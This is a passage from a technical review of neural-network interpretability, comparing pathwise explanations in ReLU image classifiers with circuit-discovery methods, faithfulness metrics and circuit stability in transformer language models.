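A class path may also change when the analyst chooses different photographs of the same class. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this problem for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers select to explain a behaviour. Their procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs the selection algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It certifies a unit as part of the circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the algorithm omits it in more than that share. It leaves the remaining units undecided.

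They prove, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the certified decisions stay the same after up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting an example. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, the guarantee covers five changes. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.5$ it covers none, whatever the value of $\tau$. A useful guarantee therefore requires units that the algorithm selects even from a small fraction of the examples.

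For the class "African crocodile", the procedure kept a unit that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On several sets of unusual images, the certified circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units. These results are better evidence than stability alone, because the images differed from those used to find the circuits. The guarantee covers only a few changes to the example set. If nearly all the photographs showed crocodiles in water, a unit that responds to water could easily be kept.

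The procedure of Anani and colleagues resembles the threshold of Xie and colleagues, since both keep units that an algorithm selects often. But Xie and colleagues count how often a unit appears in the paths of single images, so a unit that matters for only a third of the class appears in a low share of paths. Anani and colleagues rerun the selection on groups of images, so they could certify the same unit if its average score across a group is reliably high.

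### Small changes to the input

A tiny change to an image can change its path. In the worked network, the pathwise algorithm selects $\{h_1,h_3\}$ at $(2,2.01)$, where $h_1$ has a value of 0.01. At $(2,1.99)$, $h_1$ is inactive and the algorithm selects only $h_3$. The output is 1 at both points, but the Jaccard similarity of the two paths is 0.5, and the attribution map changes from $(-2,+2.01)$ to blank. Jaccard similarity gives a unit that contributes 0.01 the same weight as one that contributes 4, so a version weighted by contribution would describe such cases better.

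Stability also depends on the selection rule. The points $(1.99,4)$ and $(2.01,4)$ lie in the same linear region, with all three hidden units active. NeuronMCT ranks units by the absolute size of their contribution. When limited to one unit per layer, it selects $h_1$ at the first point and $h_2$ at the second, because their values cross at $x_1=2$. The two paths have a similarity of one third, and the explanation switches from a unit that supports the positive class to one that opposes it. The pathwise rule selects $h_1$ at both points, because $h_2$ never passes its threshold.

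Adversarial images are a harder case because a small change to the picture changes the predicted class. If paths follow the network's processing, the path should change too. Qiu and colleagues measured what share of an image's path also belongs to the class path for its predicted class. In LeNet, the share was almost always 100% for ordinary test images and mostly lower for adversarial ones. In AlexNet, the largest drop came in the middle layers, where the convolutional layers end.

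They also built the path for the second most likely class. For that class, adversarial images overlapped more with the class path than ordinary images did, probably because the second class was often the correct one. A detector that combined both overlaps had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet and mostly 0.85 to 0.89 for AlexNet and ResNet-50. So two images with the same predicted class can have very different paths, and the difference helps identify predictions that the network reached in an unusual way.

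Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, reached a similar result with another method. They traced each pixel's influence forward through VGG-16 and recorded, for each of 5,696 channels, how much of the image had its strongest routes through that channel. They then used these records to compare each of 400 adversarial CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary image of the class the network now predicted. The adversarial image was further from the ordinary image than the unaltered original was, even though the network assigned the adversarial image to the ordinary image's class.

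Rotated or cropped images gave results close to those for the original, even when the predicted class changed. This could mean that the paths depend more on the picture than on the prediction. But the rotated image was compared with a version of the same photograph and with a different photograph, so it would have been closer to the original in any case. A second photograph of the original class would have been a better comparison.

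Lyu and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference between classes, based on 60 images, six from each class. Their algorithm keeps only the channels that are important for classification, so the paths may already contain information about the class before they compare the classes.

### A fair test

To compare selection rules, an experimenter should give every path the same number of units in each layer. Otherwise a rule can score well by selecting more units. Unequal sizes also limit how similar two paths can be. If one path contains 10% of the units and another 30%, their similarity can't exceed one third. The comparison should include the pathwise rule, NeuronMCT, relevance and a rule that takes the most active units. If this last rule separated the classes as well as the others, comparing contributions to the classes would add nothing to cross-input consistency.

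The random baseline should draw from each image's active units, because images of one class already tend to activate the same units. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, two images activate 2,000 each, and 1,500 are active for both. Two random paths of 1,000 units each would have a similarity of about 23% if drawn from the active units, compared with 14% if drawn from the whole layer. A second baseline should keep the target class fixed while changing the images, to measure how much of the similarity comes from the target.

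Experimenters should also test class paths on images they didn't use to build them. They could check, for example, whether the path of a new husky photograph is closer to the class path for huskies than to the one for foxes. The new images should include misclassified ones. If the network labels a husky photograph "red fox", the photograph's path should resemble those of other images that the network labels "red fox", unless the network made the mistake in an unusual way.

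Finally, the experimenter should keep only one class path, run the network on new images of every class, and report how often the network wrongly predicts that path's class. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers, offers two useful precedents. It compares its class circuits with randomly chosen connections. It also gives the excluded connections values from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object, instead of setting them to zero. The rest of the network still receives a plausible background, so a failure is more likely to come from missing evidence for the class than from an input unlike anything in training.

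## Do the findings carry over to language models?

The formulas for path models do not carry over to language models, but many of the difficulties in testing a path do. Researchers who study language models also select a small part of a network and check whether it reproduces the output. Their results depend on how they treat the rest of the network and how large the selected part is.

### Why the path formula fails in a transformer

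Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Blocks of hidden units, called MLPs, process each token's list separately, while attention heads move information from one token to another.

An attention head scores each token it can attend to by taking the dot product of a vector computed from that token and one computed from the current token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then outputs $\sum_j a_jv_j$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is another vector computed from that token. Both $a_j$ and $v_j$ depend on the input, so their product is not linear in the input.

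For example, suppose one token has the value $x$ and the attention weight $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the only other token has the value 0. At $x=2$, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. At $x=3$, the weight rises to 0.95 and the output to 2.86, but keeping the weight fixed at 0.88 would give 2.64. The head isn't exactly linear in any region around $x=2$.

Many transformers also use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a unit's value $z$ by the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$. This multiplier is 0.84 at $z=1$ and 0.98 at $z=2$, whereas ReLU's is 1 for every positive value. A unit with $z=-1$ still outputs −0.16, so units are no longer either active or inactive, and there are no activation patterns to define linear regions. Normalisation layers, which divide a token's numbers by their standard deviation, add another factor that changes with the input.

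Holding all these factors at their values from the original run makes the model linear again. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the GELU multipliers in this way. They then score each hidden unit by its value times its gradient, which is NeuronMCT's score with the sign kept. The resulting linear formula is exact only at the original input, whereas a ReLU network's formula holds throughout a region. It also can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, because it treats the attention weights as constants. Yao and colleagues use it to shortlist units, which they then test by intervening on the real model.

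### How an algorithm selects a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. The components are usually whole attention heads or MLP blocks, which are much coarser than hidden units, but some researchers select single units. Even at the coarser level, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 connections to choose from in Gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters.

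A pathwise explanation concerns one prediction, while a circuit usually has to explain a task across many prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. A typical discovery algorithm would handle it as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The book on the table", and subtract the probability of plural verbs from that of singular verbs. This difference is the task metric.
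2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", and save the values that every connection carries.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the values on one connection with those from the corrupted prompt. The change in the metric is that connection's score. Repeat this for every connection.
4. Average each connection's score over many pairs of prompts.
5. Keep the connections with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, and drop any that no longer join up with the rest.

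Researchers call the replacement in step 3 "activation patching". Exact patching takes two runs per connection for each prompt, or about 158 million runs for 79,000 connections and 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead approximates the effect by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the gradient. NeuronMCT uses the same approximation, but its baseline is zero rather than a corrupted prompt. A more accurate version of EAP, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts.

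Wu and colleagues replace this average with conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed for hidden units. They prove that when an output is the sum of several branches, conductance ranks the branches by how much replacing each one changes the output, whereas integrated gradients may not. They also built circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits built with conductance were at least as similar across samples as those built with EAP-IG.

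### Does the circuit reproduce the output?

The counterpart of output consistency is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, define it as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(N)$ is the full model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative, $m(C)$ is the preference when everything outside the circuit has replacement values, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every component has replacement values. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit gives the same preference as the full model.

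The formula also applies to the small ReLU network at $(1,4)$. The full network outputs 3, the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ gives 4 with $h_2$ masked, and masking every hidden unit gives −1. The path's faithfulness is therefore $5/4=1.25$. It exceeds 1 because the path leaves out $h_2$, which counts against the positive class.

Mueller and colleagues use two scores because whether a faithfulness of 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. The first score increases with faithfulness, which suits a search for components that favour an answer, as in the pathwise algorithm. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 1, which suits an account of everything the model does. Both scores combine results from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

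The table gives the distance score for some of their methods, where lower is better. In the "names" task, the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. It shows the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method and replacement values | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit |
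|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching, values from another prompt | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |

Xie and colleagues' masking tests lacked a control like the random circuits, which do far worse than the circuits found by EAP. The random circuits' distance score of about 0.75 is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half of the connections. Exact patching isn't reliably best, possibly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it to save time. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of replacing many at once.

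The treatment of unselected components matters here, as it does for ReLU paths. On GPT-2, EAP seems much better with values from another prompt than with average values (0.03 against 0.29), but the test also used values from another prompt, so it favoured circuits found in the same way. With the known circuit, average values did slightly better. This difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that part of the large gap on GPT-2 comes from matching the search to the test.

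The problem also appears outside this benchmark. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in the replacement procedure often change the score significantly, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that the choice of procedure can even reverse the ranking of methods. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reached completely different conclusions about the same hidden units depending on whether they were set to zero or replaced with values from other prompts.

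Circuit size also matters, but the distance score partly hides this because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of size. Circuits with between 0.1% and 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would get an excellent score of about 0.014. In Llama-3.1-8b, which has over 1.5 million connections by Sun's count, 1% is about 15,000 connections, far too many to read. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore gives small circuits more weight. It also measures the effect of replacing the circuit's own values, because a faithful circuit may be unnecessary if other components can compensate.

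Faithfulness can also be misleading for single prompts. Wu and colleagues report one prompt on which a circuit of 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They found that such extreme values usually occur when the full model's preference is almost the same on the corrupted and clean prompts, because the formula divides by the difference. For example, if the preference changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

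A circuit that is highly faithful on the prompts used to discover it won't necessarily perform well on others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time. When two circuits of equal size came from the same method, the one that was more faithful on the discovery prompts sometimes performed worse on new prompts.

### Does the circuit stay the same?

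Stability is the counterpart of cross-input consistency. A circuit is stable if it contains mostly the same components when the researcher changes the prompts, the data sample or the algorithm's settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested all three changes on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were choosing between names, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one given.

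Méloux and colleagues first drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset, sampling with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for new prompts of the same type and 0.799 for paraphrases. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which seems odd. This may be because sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so each dataset contains less information. The paraphrase figure also excludes the verb task, so it isn't directly comparable.

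Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of individual connections. Under exact patching in GPT-2 small, a connection's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce an uncertainty of 100% to 10%, so this variation alone doesn't make a circuit unreliable. The remaining noise matters most for connections near the cut-off, which can enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in score. The researchers acknowledge that a few borderline connections could explain some of the instability and that a circuit may have a stable core.

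Other results are more encouraging. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 across only three runs with different random seeds and discovery prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable contributions was among the most effective strategies in a competition based on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues.

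Changing the form of a sentence can have a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This need not contradict the paraphrase result, since Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and a paraphrase may change the sentence less than a new template does.

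As with class paths, high overlap between circuits for the same task means little without a comparison to circuits for different tasks. Wu and colleagues tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, hoping that each model would use the same circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar problem with coarse components. Circuits for single examples of a task shared many components, and removing the shared ones hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped heavily, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

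Sun avoids the cut-off by scoring every connection and comparing the rankings. He divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and computed the rankings for Gemma-2-2b. Grouping subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This is useful evidence that a change of circuit can accompany a real change in ability. However, comparing rankings gives thousands of unimportant connections as much weight as the few that matter.

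A change of circuit is not always a fault. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on logical expressions with and without brackets. Brackets make no difference if the only operator is "not", but they can change the answer if the expression also contains "and" or "or". The circuits changed in all these cases, but performance fell sharply only for the expressions with "not" alone. Sun therefore couldn't predict the failure from the circuit comparison without also knowing when the brackets should matter.

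### Can different circuits give the same output?

In one test by Méloux and colleagues, changing only the algorithm's settings produced very different circuits that were about equally faithful. They ran seven versions on the later-year task with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Six of the circuits changed the model's output on 19% or 20% of the prompts. One of these had 10 connections and another had 28, but they shared only three (a Jaccard similarity of 0.086).

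Three shared connections are far more than chance would produce in a model with at least tens of thousands of them, and because the circuits differ in size, their similarity could be at most 0.36. But seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections do not appear in the larger one. For the other two tasks, the circuits changed the output on 69% to 82% of the prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether several good circuits exist.

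*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with the size of the model that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between them doesn't change the prediction. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that discovery algorithms usually find them or that the model relies on each equally.

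*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* instead tests every subset of a specific group of hidden units in pretrained models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So whether alternatives exist may depend on the prompt as well as the model. Overlap also can't replace a test of faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate overlap between two circuits did not predict how faithful they were.

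### How much of a unit's effect passes through one head?

In a ReLU network, the path formula gives the contribution of any chain of active units directly from the weights. Yao and colleagues obtain a similar quantity for a transformer by intervening twice. They studied the billion-parameter model pythia-1b on pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

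They run the model on the singular sentence but give one hidden unit its value from the plural sentence. The unit's sufficiency is the resulting shift in the verb preference, as a share of the full difference between the two sentences. They then repeat the swap while blocking one attention head, which means preventing the swap from changing what that head carries to the point where the model predicts the verb. The routed sufficiency of unit $n$ through head $h$ is the part of the effect that disappears:

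$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n\to h}=\mathrm{Suff}(n)-\mathrm{Suff}(n;\,h\text{ blocked}).$$

For example, if the swap shifts the preference by 10% of the full difference, but only 4% when the head is blocked, 6 of the 10 percentage points pass through that head. The amounts for different heads don't have to add up to the whole effect, because the rest of the model can respond to each intervention.

With this measure, they found that the model came to rely on different components during training while its behaviour stayed much the same. Accuracy was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. At first the most important head was in layer 15, with a score of 49% (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency). By the end its score had fallen to 4%, and a head in layer 13 had risen from below 4% to 67%. The hidden units also switched from feeding mainly into the layer-15 head to feeding mainly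 into the layer-13 head. A circuit found in one saved version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later version that gives nearly the same answers.

In the final model, the researchers reduced the circuit to the layer-13 head and 18 hidden units. Replacing these with average values lowered the preference for the correct verb form from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Replacing them with their values from the other sentence moved the preference to −2.29, 83% of the way to the −3.48 that the other sentence produces. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. The researchers deliberately kept strong units that oppose the correct verb, which the pathwise algorithm does not do.

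The 83% shows that these components control most of the choice between singular and plural. They might not be enough on their own, because the rest of the model was still running. Choosing the components involved manual judgement, so another team might find a somewhat different circuit.

### Which findings are still untested?

None of these studies repeats Khakzar and colleagues' count of selected units that had been inactive in the original run. The same count would mean little with GELU, since almost no unit outputs exactly zero. A researcher could instead compare each component's contribution in the full model with its contribution when only the circuit works normally. A component that contributes almost nothing in the full model but a lot in the circuit would suggest that the replacement values had created a new route to the answer.

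The pathwise rule for choosing units is also untested on language models, and their large vocabularies may cause problems. With $K$ classes, a selected unit may favour a rival class over the target by up to $\ln(K-1)$. If every possible next token counts as a class, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens raises this limit to about 10.8. Circuit studies mostly avoid the problem by comparing the correct answer with chosen alternatives, such as singular with plural verbs. But choosing different alternatives changes the task being studied and may lead to a different circuit.

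The evidence also comes mainly from short prompts with a clear right answer, and from models with at most nine billion parameters. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability may look different in less clear-cut reasoning or open-ended writing. A long answer consists of many predicted tokens, and each may depend on different components, so researchers would have to decide whether to look for one circuit for the whole answer or one for each token.
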